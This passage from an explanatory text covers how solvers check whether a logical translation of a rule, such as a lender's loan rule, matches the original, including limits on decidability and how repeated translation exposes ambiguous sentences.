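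The loan rule is a policy, not a theorem, so a solver can't prove it from arithmetic alone. But giving the solver too much background information can still make a wrong translation pass the check. Suppose the lender has another rule that refuses everyone with an account under a year old. If the solver assumes that rule, the right and wrong groupings of the loan rule become equivalent, because the other rule already refuses the applicants on whom they differ. The background should include only facts about the vocabulary, such as that the number of late payments is a whole number, and leave out the lender's other rules and the facts in a knowledge graph.

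### What a solver can decide

Equivalence is undecidable for full first-order logic, so solvers have time limits, and a pair that reaches the limit remains unsettled. This happened in 0.66% of Karia and colleagues' results. Unsettled pairs are more common in Lean, whose logic is richer. Wu and colleagues checked 322 statements that Lean had accepted as well formed and proved 174 of them equivalent to their references. Their search was limited, so some of the other 148 may also be correct.

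Most rules in this field are much easier to check. For propositional formulas, a solver can always answer the question, although it may take a long time if there are many atoms.

Simple thresholds make the check only slightly harder. If R uses an income limit of 30,000 and R′ uses 25,000, only three ranges matter: below 25,000, from 25,000 up to 30,000, and 30,000 or more. Both formulas treat all incomes within a range the same way, so testing one value from each range, in every combination with the other conditions, covers all possible applicants. An income of 27,000 would reveal the difference between the formulas, provided the applicant also had late payments or a new account.

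Equivalence is also decidable for Horn rules whose heads contain no new variables. For example, a translation of the rule about mothers and husbands might swap father and child. To test whether the rule implies the translation, a program invents people who satisfy the translation's body, so that Mira is Col's mother and is married to Fen. It then applies the original rule until no new facts appear. This adds only the fact that Fen is Col's father. The translation requires Col to be Fen's father, so the two rules are not equivalent. If the test had succeeded, the program would have repeated it in the other direction.

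This procedure always finishes because the rules never introduce a new person. A rule such as "everyone who has a parent has a parent who also has a parent" can keep introducing new people, so the same procedure might never finish.

For rules that hold only some of the time, the solver can compare the logical part, but a program or person must separately check the percentage and the group it refers to.

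An ambiguous description has no single R′. Clark and Katz cite an audit in which up to 48% of the sentences in collections of translated logic had more than one legitimate formula. Repeating the translation can reveal some of this ambiguity. Suppose a translator picks the intended meaning of an ambiguous sentence 80% of the time. The sentence would then pass one round trip 80% of the time, but five independent translations would all match the rule only 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

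Requiring all five translations to match also causes more false alarms. If the translator makes an unrelated mistake in 3% of translations, the check will flag about 14% of clear and correct descriptions (1 − 0.97⁵). If the translator always resolves the ambiguity in the same way, repeating the translation won't reveal it. Other models, a grammar or a few human readers are more likely to find the second meaning. The developer can then rewrite the sentence to remove the ambiguity. For the loan rule, repeating the income condition on both sides of the "or" is enough.
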